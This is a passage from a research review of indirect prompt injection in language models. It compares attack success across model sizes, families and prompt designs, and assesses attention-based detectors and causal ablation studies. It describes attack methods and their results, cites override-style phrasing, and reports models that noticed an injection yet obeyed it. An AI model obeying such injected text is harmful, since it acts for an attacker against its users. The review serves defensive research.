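The check is only rough because the tasks differ in other ways. For instance, an extra sentence fits more naturally into a summary than into a short answer. Vicuna-13B's result is also hard to explain, because it was one of the models most affected by position in the other study, yet its ASR rose less here than GPT-3.5-turbo's. Prompt order probably explains part of the disagreement, but it would be more likely to close the gap between weak and able models than to make the able ones do worse.

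### Warnings and worked examples in the prompt

Li and colleagues told every model in the prompt to ignore instructions in the search results. BIPIA's standard prompt for emails contains only a description of the assistant's job and a request for a concise answer. If GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude were better at following instructions, they would obey the warning more often and look more robust in Li and colleagues' test. In BIPIA, without that warning, the same skill would make them more likely to follow the injected instructions.

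Each prompt in the earlier version of the planted-question study also included four worked examples, in the same format of question, search results and answer. These may have taught the models to answer the question at the top. More capable models might pick up that pattern more reliably, but every model received both the examples and the warning, so the main results cannot separate their effects.

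Yi and colleagues found some evidence that changes to the prompt affect GPT-3.5-Turbo. The defences they tested on it included putting border lines around the external content, giving examples of correct responses to attacks, moving the content to an earlier turn of the conversation, and inserting a special character between its words. These methods lowered the attack success rate but did not stop every attack. This makes it more plausible that the prompt helped GPT-3.5-Turbo in the planted-question test, but it does not show that the prompt helped GPT-3.5-Turbo more than it helped the open-weight models, as the explanation requires.

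Li and colleagues also added a phrase to the injected question that told the model to disregard what came before. The phrase made GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-v1 do significantly worse, but had less effect on Falcon-40B and Vicuna-13B. The researchers suggest that the open-weight models may not have been able to follow the phrase. A simpler possibility is that their accuracy was already too low to fall much further. Without the phrase, Falcon-40B's accuracy on the user's questions in Natural Questions was 3.2%, and Vicuna-13B's was 2.6%. In either case, the closed models' drop means that their lead depended partly on how the attacker worded the injection.

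### Two hypotheses about ability

Li and colleagues proposed that instruction tuning had "overfitted" some models to follow any instruction in the prompt. Their comparison of tuned and untuned models only partly supports this. When the injected text was a question about the passage, the tuned Vicuna-13B lost 93.2% of its accuracy on Natural Questions, and the untuned LLaMA-13B lost 88.9%. When it was an unrelated instruction, Vicuna-13B lost 73.7% and LLaMA-13B lost 38.2%, but Alpaca-7B, another tuned model, lost only 23.0%.

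Yi and colleagues proposed that more capable models carry out injected instructions more effectively because they understand language better. In the later version of their study, Li and colleagues reached a similar view about models that are good at following instructions, and also concluded that weaker models favour the end of the prompt.

Both hypotheses could be true. A weak model might answer the planted question because it came last, and a capable model might add the advertisement because it understood the request and treated it as compatible with the user's. Neither group ran its models on the other's test. Running that test with both prompt orders, and with and without the warning, would have shown which of these differences put GPT-3.5-Turbo at opposite ends of the two rankings.

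## Do larger or more capable models follow injected text more often?

Larger models sometimes follow injected text more often, but size alone doesn't predict susceptibility well. In some model families, attacks succeed more often against the larger versions. In others, the success rate rises and falls with size or hardly changes, and two models of the same size can have very different rates. Capability, meaning how well a model performs ordinary tasks, depends on training as well as size. Among recent models, the more capable ones tend to resist injected text better, though there are notable exceptions.

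### Trying and managing

Shayegani and colleagues hold that models that are better at following instructions also obey instructions hidden in data, which implies that they should follow injected text more often. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) suggest instead, in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, that such models are less likely to confuse the developer's instructions with outside ones.

Both arguments could be right, because an attack needs two things to succeed. The model has to try to do what the injected text asks, and it has to manage it:

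$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{manages} \mid \text{tries})$$

Here are three invented models facing a fairly difficult injected task:

| Model | Chance of trying | Chance of managing, if it tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Large | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.5% |

The chance that a model attempts the injected task falls with each increase in size. The attack success rate (ASR) still more than triples from the small model to the medium one, because the medium model is four times as likely to complete the task once it starts. The small and large models have similar ASRs because the small model attempts the task more often but completes a smaller share of its attempts.

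Now suppose the injected task is so easy that every model succeeds whenever it tries. The rates become 60%, 50% and 10% for the small, medium and large models, so each larger model is safer. Studies of the same models could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the medium model is safer than the small one, depending on whether they used the easy task or the difficult one.

Some attacks seem to fail because the model can't do what they require. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) breaks down its results for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, by the task each attack set. Attacks that required the model to repeat a given string word for word always succeeded, while those that required a reply in Pig Latin never did. The model may have ignored the Pig Latin requests, or it may have tried and got them wrong.

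*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which measured how well injections found on real web pages work, reports similar failures. When models received raw page code, many attacks failed because the model produced no usable output. Small models were still the most susceptible overall, with attacks working 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% each for medium and closed models.

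The same study gives some support to the idea that models that understand text better detect injections more often. Closed models identified the attack in 25.1% of cases and small models in 4.8%, but large open models did so less often (13.8%) than medium ones (20.7%). Some models warned about the injection and still followed it.

### Within one family

Comparing models from one family comes closest to isolating the effect of size, since a developer usually trains them on similar data with similar methods. Early evidence suggested that larger models follow injected text more often. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, which gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries.

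One winning entry, called Prompt Injection, has 1,000 examples. Each prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise sentences, shows it several worked examples, and says not to follow any instructions in the sentences. The last of these sentences is a command, which the model should repeat or capitalise without carrying it out.

McKenzie and colleagues measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation, so lower is better. They compared models by training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The loss was high for the smallest models and fell until about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs. Above that, it rose in every series of models.

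The proposed explanation is that the smallest models cannot even do the copying task, somewhat larger ones pick up the pattern from the worked examples, and the largest start to obey the injected command. Among large models, the highest losses were in two series that developers had fine-tuned after the initial training, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This fits the argument that models that follow instructions better are more at risk.

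McKenzie and colleagues point out that this measure can mislead, because the loss can rise when a model becomes more confident in an answer that was already wrong. If the probability of the correct continuation falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the model would probably answer wrongly in both cases. Most of the models were also just text predictors. They received the user's task and the injected command as one passage, with no role labels, so the result is weak evidence about a modern assistant that reads a web page through a tool.

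Such trends do not always continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the contest's tasks and found that performance recovered on six of the 11. On the Prompt Injection task, performance had instead improved before it got worse. A follow-up on translation, *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), found that larger models often did worse when the text to translate contained an injection, especially if the prompt had no examples. A single example translation prevented this in the Llama 2 models. The tuned chat versions of Llama 2 improved with size or recovered after a dip, so instruction tuning seemed to help here.

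Much stronger evidence that larger models can be more susceptible comes from search. A search engine can use a language model to rank its results by relevance, and someone who controls one of the pages can add text to push it to the top. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated and extended an earlier study of such attacks. They first asked each model to choose between documents with no injection. They then injected text into a document the model had not chosen, and counted the attack as successful if the model switched to that document.

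They tried two kinds of attack. One tells the model outright to choose the document. The other changes the criteria, so that the model is supposed to count the document as the most relevant. These are the success rates when the model chose between two passages and the injected text came at the end of one of them:

| Model | Direct order | Changed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
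| Qwen-3, 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-3, 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-3, 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen-3, 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3, 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3, 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3, 27B | 99.1% | 70.9% |

Attack success rates mostly rise with size in Gemma-3 but follow no simple pattern in Qwen-3. The direct order worked almost every time on Qwen-3's smallest model, so the rate had little room to rise. The attack on the criteria worked on three quarters of attempts at 0.6B, almost never at 1.7B, and nearly always at 14B. Yin and colleagues still regard size as a main driver of susceptibility, but say that how susceptibility changes with size depends on the model family and the attack.

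The 1B Gemma-3 model's low ASR may not mean that it resists injected text, because it ranked documents poorly even without an attack. It scored 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while an ordinary keyword search scored 0.51. A model that always named the first passage, whatever it contained, would have an ASR of zero because injected text could not change its choice.

Inability doesn't explain the rest of the curve. The 4B model scored 0.67 without an attack, so it could rank documents reasonably well, and obeying the direct order takes no more skill than naming a document. Yet it obeyed in only 61% of cases, while the 12B model obeyed in 96%. The larger model seems to have had a stronger tendency to obey, as Shayegani and colleagues would predict.

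The harm to the search results also grew with model size in both families, though not at every step. Averaged over four attack settings, the ranking score fell by 40% for Gemma-3-4B and 78% for Gemma-3-12B, and by 55% for Qwen-3-0.6B and 74% for Qwen-3-14B. But this part of the experiment put injected text into every irrelevant document on the list, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could seldom do that.

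The rise with size is weaker in Qwen-2.5, an older family. Yu and colleagues gave six models the same set of 480 prompts, made from 40 attacks, six ways of framing them and two kinds of harmless data:

| Model | Accuracy on the user's task, no attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 47.0% |
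| Qwen-2.5-14B | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The ASR rises by 15 points from the smallest Qwen model to the 7B one, then falls by 4.5 points at 14B. This drop is weak evidence of a hump like the one in the invented example. To fit the 14B model on a single graphics card, Yu and colleagues stored its parameters at lower precision, which can change how a model behaves. With 480 prompts, the drop could also be chance.

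### Agents, capability and reasoning

All these tests used attacks that the researchers or earlier authors had written. Bazinska and colleagues instead collected attacks from people playing a game, then tested 34 models with the strongest attacks. Their benchmark, b3, has 10 situations, each of which tests an agent at a single step of its work. In one, a travel planner has just fetched several web pages, and the attacker wants it to put a phishing link in the itinerary.

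The game randomly assigned each of 947 players to one of seven models. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues reran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the 210 that worked best on average. Each situation has three levels of defence: a simple system prompt, a more careful one, and the simple one with the model itself acting as a judge. The researchers ran each of these 210 attacks five times at each level of its situation, for a total of 3,150 responses per model. Each response gets a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it achieves the attacker's goal, and the model's vulnerability score is the average.

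Their headline finding is that size has no meaningful effect. Without reasoning, meaning the intermediate text that some models write before they answer, the larger versions in six families did no better than the smaller ones, and occasionally did worse. With reasoning, larger versions did somewhat better overall. These are some of the scores with reasoning turned on, where lower is safer:

| Family | Larger version | Middle version | Smaller version |
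|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 0.31 (mini) | 0.38 (nano) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.36 (Pro) | 0.50 (Flash) | 0.53 (Flash-Lite) |
| gpt-oss | 0.44 (120B) | | 0.45 (20B) |
| Claude 4 | 0.31 (Opus) | | 0.25 (Sonnet) |

"No meaningful effect" is a fair summary of the whole set of models, but not of every family. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite is large, but in gpt-oss, six times as many parameters made almost no difference, and in Claude 4 the smaller version was safer. Developers of the closed models don't publish their sizes, so a "larger" closed model here means one in a higher tier of the developer's range.

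Capability predicted vulnerability better than size did. Models that scored higher on an outside index of agent skills tended to be less vulnerable, the opposite of the correlation that Yi and colleagues found on BIPIA. This may be partly because developers had since begun training models to resist injections. However, the two most capable models on the index, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by its developer's standards, ranked first. On another benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded three times as often against GPT-5 as against GPT-5 nano.

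In four of the 10 situations behind the b3 scores, the attacker is the user typing into the chat, so the scores do not measure indirect injection alone. Bazinska and colleagues also did not measure how well the models did their intended tasks, so an agent could score low partly because it does little at all.

Turning reasoning on made most models safer. This comparison is cleaner than the one between sizes, because Bazinska and colleagues could switch reasoning on and off in many of the models without changing anything else. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, two of the smallest models, which became more vulnerable with reasoning on. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a certain size before reasoning helps. That is plausible, since a weak model might reason its way into obeying the attacker, but two models are weak evidence.

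*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) reports a more mixed result from three pairs of models, each with one reasoning model and one ordinary model. General prompt injections succeeded at an average rate of 58.2% against the reasoning models and 67.4% against the others. The reasoning models' advantage came entirely from the Llama and Qwen pairs, as the two DeepSeek models were about equal.

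The reasoning models were more vulnerable to other types of attack. An automated method that refines a jailbreak over many steps succeeded 63% of the time against the reasoning models and 31% against the others. Attacks that add a string of tokens to the end of a prompt succeeded 30% of the time against the reasoning models and 8% against the others. However, each of these two comparisons rests on a single test prompt or method, and the paired models differ in more than reasoning. The Llama pair, for example, consists of a 49B model from Nvidia and a 70B model from Meta.

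### A request that takes no skill

An injected request for a high grade is easy to carry out, so it tests fairly directly whether a model tries to follow it. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers from 0 to 10, in about 40,000 trials. The models graded each paper without an injection, and then with a request for full marks at the beginning, middle or end. The request was either one sentence or a long paragraph presented as overriding all earlier instructions.

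Most of the leading models of the time resisted the injections, which raised scores by an average of only 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effect on Claude Opus 4.5 was close to zero. The average increase for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was nearly 20 points. This differs from an ASR of 20%, because the average could come from a moderate increase on every paper or from full marks on a few.

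In the invented example, the small model is the most susceptible when the request is easy, and the grading results fit that pattern. But GPT-4o mini was both the only small model in the study and the oldest, so the difference could come from the other models' newer training rather than their size.

Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception among the leading models. On the longer papers, injections at the beginning or middle raised its scores by more than 10 points, mainly when the request was long. Injections at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini, like the models in the 2023 comparisons, was most affected by injections at the end. A study that placed every injection at the end would have missed Gemini 3 Pro's weakness and exaggerated the gap between the two models.

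Responses from the models that resisted the injection rarely mentioned it. For the three leading models, the rate was only 1.4% of trials, so counting warnings would badly underestimate how often a model ignores injected text.

### Across families

Models from different families can behave differently even at about the same size. Yu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 27.1% of cases against Llama-3.1-8B and 47.0% against Qwen-2.5-7B, though both models did the user's task perfectly when there was no attack. That gap is larger than any between two Qwen models in the same test. They suggest that the training or the chat template may be responsible.

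The gap was even wider in the ranking experiments among models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer. When the models had to choose the best of two or four documents, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 3% for Flan-T5-Large, 7% for Gemma-3-1B and 70% for Qwen-3-0.6B. Gemma-3-1B could hardly rank documents, but Flan-T5-Large ranked them better than Qwen-3-0.6B, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain Flan-T5-Large's low ASR.

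Flan-T5 uses an older design, the encoder-decoder, which processes the whole input in both directions before it starts to write. The other two process text only from left to right. Yin and colleagues think this design makes Flan-T5 less prone to favour whatever comes last. They may be right, but Flan-T5 was also trained differently, and they tested no other encoder-decoder family.

It is also sometimes unclear how to measure a model's size. One Qwen-3 model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Its average ASR was 84.8%, close to the ordinary 32B model's 83.6% and about twice the 1.7B model's. Total size might matter more than the number of parameters used per token, or the two large models might just have had similar training.

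Comparisons that mix model size and family are easy to misread. In *RIPA* (2026), a test of models that control robots, a 70B Llama model followed all three forms of injection every time. An 8B Llama model always followed the two forms that exploited the layout of the prompt but never followed the one that openly told it to override its instructions, so a test of that form alone would make the smaller model look safe.

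*RIPA* cautions that it tested only one model of each size and that its models also differed in family, training and provider. It set each model to always choose the most likely next token, so the 100 runs per attack were probably close to repeats of a single trial. The result shows that a large model can be fully vulnerable, but not that its size caused the vulnerability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a much larger public competition with 13 models, in which family and training mattered more than raw capability.

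Size therefore predicts very little across families. Within a family it can matter a great deal, but whether larger models are easier or harder to manipulate depends on the family and on what the attacker asks for. Among Google's models, larger Gemma-3 models were easier to manipulate as rankers, while larger Gemini 2.5 models were harder to manipulate as agents. The two families were tested in separate studies on different tasks, so the difference could come from the training or the task. Anyone who has tested the small version of a model would still need to test the large one with the same attacks.

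## Do attention weights show which text the model will follow?

In some open-weight models, the attention weights of certain heads predict fairly well whether an injection will succeed in short prompts, but they have been much less useful in long agent tasks. It is harder to establish whether attention causes a model to follow injected text, because few experiments have changed the attention weights to see what happens. Outsiders cannot run any of these tests on closed models.

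### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) looked at the last token of the prompt, which has the most direct influence on the start of the answer. When the data contained an injection, certain heads of Llama-3-8B put much less weight from this token on the original instruction and more on the injected text. In the bridge example, the original instruction is the user's question about the year. The paper calls this shift in attention the distraction effect and builds a detector on it.

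The method first adds up, for each head *h* in each layer *l*, the weights that the last token gives to the tokens of the instruction *I*:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{l,h}$$

It then looks for heads in which this sum falls under attack. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, and made 30 attacked versions by adding a simple order to ignore the instruction and say something else. For each head they calculated the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the sum over the normal sentences (*N*) and over the attacked ones (*A*). They kept the head if

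$$(\mu_N - k\,\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\,\sigma_A) > 0$$

With their default of *k* = 4, a head qualifies only if its normal mean is still above its attacked mean after each has moved four standard deviations towards the other. In Llama-3-8B, about 0.3% of heads pass, or roughly three out of 1,024. The focus score of a new prompt is the average of the sums over the set *H* of heads that passed:

$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(l,h) \in H} \mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$$

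A score below a chosen threshold counts as a sign of injection. Here are four invented heads:

| Head | Normal mean (SD) | Attacked mean (SD) | Normal mean − 4 SD | Attacked mean + 4 SD | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (0.03) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.48 | 0.36 | yes |
| B | 0.60 (0.05) | 0.40 (0.05) | 0.40 | 0.60 | no |
| C | 0.45 (0.02) | 0.15 (0.03) | 0.37 | 0.27 | yes |
| D | 0.20 (0.02) | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.12 | 0.62 | no |

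Suppose heads A and C put 0.58 and 0.44 of their weight on the user's question when the bridge page has no planted question, giving a focus score of 0.51. With the planted question, these shares fall to 0.24 and 0.18 and the score falls to 0.21, so a threshold of 0.35 would catch the injection. Head D separates the two kinds of prompt very well, but the rule excludes it because its attention to the instruction rises under attack.

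Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On one dataset, the detector scored 1.00 for four models and 0.99 for the fifth, and on another it scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Using all attention heads instead of those chosen by the default rule lowered the AUROC for Llama-3-8B on the second dataset from 0.986 to 0.821.

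These results are about detecting injections, and a model may well ignore an injection that the detector catches. The evidence about which injections succeed is less direct. Hung and colleagues found that the types of attack that succeeded more often left less total attention on the original instruction. But the types also differed in wording and length, and a longer injection may take up more attention whether or not the model obeys it.

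The researchers' public code also differs slightly from the published formula, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. The code divides the attention on the instruction by the total on the instruction and data, which leaves out role markers and other control tokens. If a head puts 0.30 of its weight on the instruction, 0.10 on the data and 0.60 on markers, the formula gives 0.30 and the code gives 0.75. They also found that the code counted an extra start token, so for some models it measured attention over a slightly wrong stretch of text.

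### Detecting an injection and predicting its success

Gupta and Tembey separated the two questions on newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They tested Attention Tracker and four other methods that read a model's internal state. For each method, they compared successful attacks with 1,000 harmless prompts, and then compared failed attacks with the same prompts. One of the other methods was PIShield, a classifier trained on the model's internal state at the last token to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones. The two methods gave opposite patterns (AUROC):

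| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model to recognise and therefore reject, which would explain why PIShield does better on failed attacks. Attention Tracker may do better on successful ones because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it. Across all attacks, Attention Tracker's AUROC was only 0.794 for Qwen and 0.707 for Gemma, well below the original results, but much of the shortfall came from attacks that failed anyway.

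They may have exaggerated this pattern by replacing some failed attacks, to get more successes, with versions that worked after adding a sentence that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so attention may have shifted partly because of the added sentence. But they made up only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen, where the gap between successful and failed attacks was just as large, so the added sentence is unlikely to be the main explanation.

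Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, went further and trained a separate classifier for each question. For every head, they calculated the instruction's share of the attention that the last token gives to the instruction and the data:

$$\rho_{l,h} = \frac{S_{\mathrm{ins}}}{S_{\mathrm{ins}} + S_{\mathrm{data}}}$$

Both classifiers multiply each head's share by a learned coefficient, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. The first estimates whether the prompt contains an injection, and the second estimates whether the model will follow it. Qin and colleagues trained the second classifier only on attacked prompts, after running the model on each one to see whether the attack worked.

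Across six open-weight models and four tasks, the first classifier detected injections perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But when Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707. The second classifier reached 0.953 on that prediction. Some of its accuracy may have come from recognising types of attack or prompt with high success rates.

The two classifiers also relied on largely different heads. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier that detects injections used about 10 heads per task, and in most of them a shift of attention towards the data indicated an injection. The classifier that predicts whether an injection will succeed used 100 to 300 heads, with roughly as many positive coefficients as negative ones. Predicting success seems to require a broader pattern than a loss of attention to the instruction.

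A detector that blocks every injection also blocks requests that the model would have handled correctly. In one test with a weakly worded prompt, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks on a task that asked it to judge the sentiment of a text. Attention Tracker would have blocked all 322. BASIS, which blocks a prompt only if both of its classifiers flag it, blocked 12.4% of them. It let through eight successful attacks, or 1.6% of the 500.

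### Long agent tasks

Most of these tests used fairly short prompts with one instruction and one piece of data. An agent may have to read long tool outputs, such as a list of bank transactions or chat messages, that contain the injection. Kawasaki and Lee were the first to test Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks. They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues and corrected the error in the code.

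They first chose the heads on synthetic sentences, as in the original method, and then chose them again on training examples from each test set. These are the average AUROCs for the five models:

| Test set | Heads chosen on synthetic sentences | Heads chosen on similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Simulated tool calls (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.95 |
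| Multi-step agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The original results replicated on short prompts, but on AgentDojo the detector was barely better than guessing. Using similar examples to choose the attention heads improved detection a lot on simulated tool calls but made little difference on AgentDojo. For Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped, so no threshold would have separated them well.

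Part of the problem may be that attention does not always shift in the direction the method assumes. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads, like head D in the example, put a larger share of their attention on the user's task when an AgentDojo prompt contained an attack. Kawasaki and Lee built an alternative, AttnDA, that can use shifts in either direction and gives more weight to heads that more clearly separate prompts with attacks from those without. Its average AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.94 when they trained it on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 when they trained it on the synthetic sentences. Attention therefore carried information about injections in agent tasks, but the useful pattern differed from the one in short prompts.

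These figures are uncertain because the AgentDojo test had only 51 samples, split between training and testing. For Gemma-2-9B, Attention Tracker's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.53 when Kawasaki and Lee chose the heads using AgentDojo examples, which should have raised it. They also tested only whether an injection was present, not whether the model followed it. If many of the attacks failed, a low AUROC would be less surprising, because Gupta and Tembey found that Attention Tracker is much weaker at detecting failed attacks.

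### Does the shift in attention cause the model to obey?

A drop in attention to the user's question could be related to a successful attack in several ways. It might help cause the model to obey the planted line, by reducing how much the question contributes to the answer. It might instead accompany obedience without causing it, for example if earlier layers have already treated the line as a command and attention then shifts to it. Or the drop might only result from unusual text, such as a line in capital letters, which could draw attention whether or not the model obeys it.

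The last explanation is unlikely to cover everything. The second BASIS classifier sorted only prompts that contained an injection, and attention still helped to distinguish the attacks that worked from those that did not. Choosing between the first two explanations is harder because Hung and colleagues, Gupta and Tembey, Kawasaki and Lee, and Qin and colleagues all measured attention without changing it, so their results are correlations. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) found that optimised attacks move a model's attention from the user's prompt to the attacker's text, but this is also a correlation.

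*IterInject* (2026) reports a direct test on Qwen3.5-27B using 90 AgentDojo attacks, of which 28 had succeeded, 30 partly succeeded and 32 failed. Successful attacks drew more attention to the injected text than failed ones, mainly in a few heads in layers 31 to 47. Blocking all attention to the injected text in those layers changed the agent's behaviour in 9 of the 28 successful cases (32%). Blocking it in layers 3 to 27 changed 4 cases, and blocking it in layers 51 to 63 changed 3.

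They also tried smaller changes, by adding a fixed number to the matching scores of the injected tokens before the softmax step. In the earlier example with three tokens, adding −1 to the injected token's score would lower its weight from 0.67 to 0.42, and adding −5 would lower it to about 0.01. These were the results in layers 31 to 47:

| Number added to the scores | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|
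| −1, successful attacks | 1 of 28 |
| −5, successful attacks | 6 of 28 |
| −10, successful attacks | 10 of 28 |
| +1, failed attacks | 5 of 32 |
| +5, failed attacks | 8 of 32 |
| +10, failed attacks | 15 of 32 |

*IterInject* concludes that attacks succeed by winning a competition for attention in these layers. The results suggest that attention there has some causal effect, since larger changes altered more outcomes in both directions. But 19 of the 28 successful attacks still worked when no token could attend to the injected text in those layers, so in most cases the text must have influenced the answer by another route. Earlier layers may have already passed the information on to other tokens.

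The experiment was also small, and blocking the middle layers changed only five more cases than blocking the earlier ones. Adding 10 to a token's attention score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 22,000, which is probably far more than any natural difference between prompts. Adding 1, a more realistic change, altered 5 of the 32 failed attacks. The controls blocked the same text in other layers. Also blocking ordinary text in the same layers would help show whether the effect was specific to the injection.

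Work on related problems gives mixed support to the causal claim. *Seeing No Evil* (2026), a study of image-based jailbreaks, reduced the attack success rate against a vision-language model from 88% to 26% by strengthening the model's attention to the system prompt. However, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that text wrapped around a harmful request received about the same amount of attention whether or not the model complied. Small changes to the attention of important heads had weak and inconsistent effects, while removing carefully chosen heads reduced compliance much more. A head can therefore affect whether the model complies even when the overall division of attention does not predict compliance.

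A model can also attend strongly to the correct text and still give the wrong answer. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) uses "injection" to mean editing the model's internal activations, not planting text. After the edit, a 7B model's attention to the true topic of the request rose to 2.0–3.4 times its normal level. This is consistent with a head's effect depending on both its attention weights and the value vectors it collects.

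*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), a study of how persuasive text changes a model's answers, suggests a more convincing test. The researchers changed the output of earlier attention layers, which shifted the answer, and recorded the resulting changes in the attention patterns of certain later heads. Imposing the changed patterns without altering the earlier layers reproduced a substantial part of the shift, and preventing the patterns from changing removed a substantial part of it. A similar test for injection could take a prompt on which an attack failed and impose the attention patterns from a run in which it succeeded.

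Other researchers have looked for causes in the model's hidden state, the vector of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced this state at one late layer of Qwen3-4B with an average from attacks that the model had resisted. This stopped 90.5% of the attacks that had succeeded, while replacing only that layer's attention output stopped 21.4%. The result suggests that by this layer the state already contained most of the information that determined the outcome, although the attacks were mostly in the user's message.

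### Comparing attention across models

None of these studies shows that differences in attention explain why one model has a higher ASR than another. Qin and colleagues come closest. They calculated a robustness score for a model with a particular prompt by averaging the second classifier's predictions over many attacks and subtracting the result from 1. Over 144 combinations of model, task and prompt wording, this score had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the actual ASR, meaning that ranking the combinations by score gave almost exactly the reverse of ranking them by ASR.

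This correlation is less informative than it looks, because Qin and colleagues trained the classifier on each model's own successes and failures. If its predictions are accurate, their average must be close to the model's ASR. Such a classifier also normally includes a constant that matches its average prediction to the success rate in the training data, so it could reproduce much of the difference between two models even if attention had no predictive value. A stronger test would be to train the classifier on some models and predict the ASR of others, though attention heads do not correspond across models.

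The effect of model size on robustness depended on the prompt. With the most basic prompt, the average robustness score fell from 0.42 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.21 for Qwen3-32B, so the larger model looked more vulnerable. With a prompt that repeated the task and included an explicit safety rule, the smaller model scored 0.52 and the larger one 0.84. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models follow injected instructions more readily when the prompt sets few boundaries, but also make better use of clear ones.

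Raw attention scores are even harder to compare. Gupta and Tembey's version of Attention Tracker selected 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma, and measured how far the attention in those heads had moved to the untrusted text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their published averages for successful and failed attacks imply an overall average of about 0.61 for Qwen and 0.59 for Gemma, yet 40% of the attacks succeeded against Qwen and 28% against Gemma. This comparison is not conclusive, because it covers only two models, with different heads and partly different attacks, but it shows that similar attention scores can go with quite different success rates.

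Hung and colleagues note that usually only the developer can read a closed model's attention weights, unless it chooses to release summaries such as focus scores. In the planted-question study, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the user's question more reliably than the open-weight models did. It may have put more attention on that question, or it may have given the planted question plenty of attention and still not acted on it. The claim that closed models attend more to the user is therefore an inference that their answers alone cannot confirm.

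## Can the model tell who is speaking, and does that decide what it does?

Open-weight models often represent text that sounds like a user as if it came from the user, even inside a tool's output, and attacks succeed more often when this happens. However, a model can also detect that a command is suspicious and fail to act on that. Role confusion helps explain why injection works, but it explains less about why some models resist it better than others.

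The case for role confusion comes mainly from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which argues that models infer who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds and give little weight to its role label. On this account, an assistant reading the bridge page answers the planted question because it sounds like a user's.

### How a role probe works

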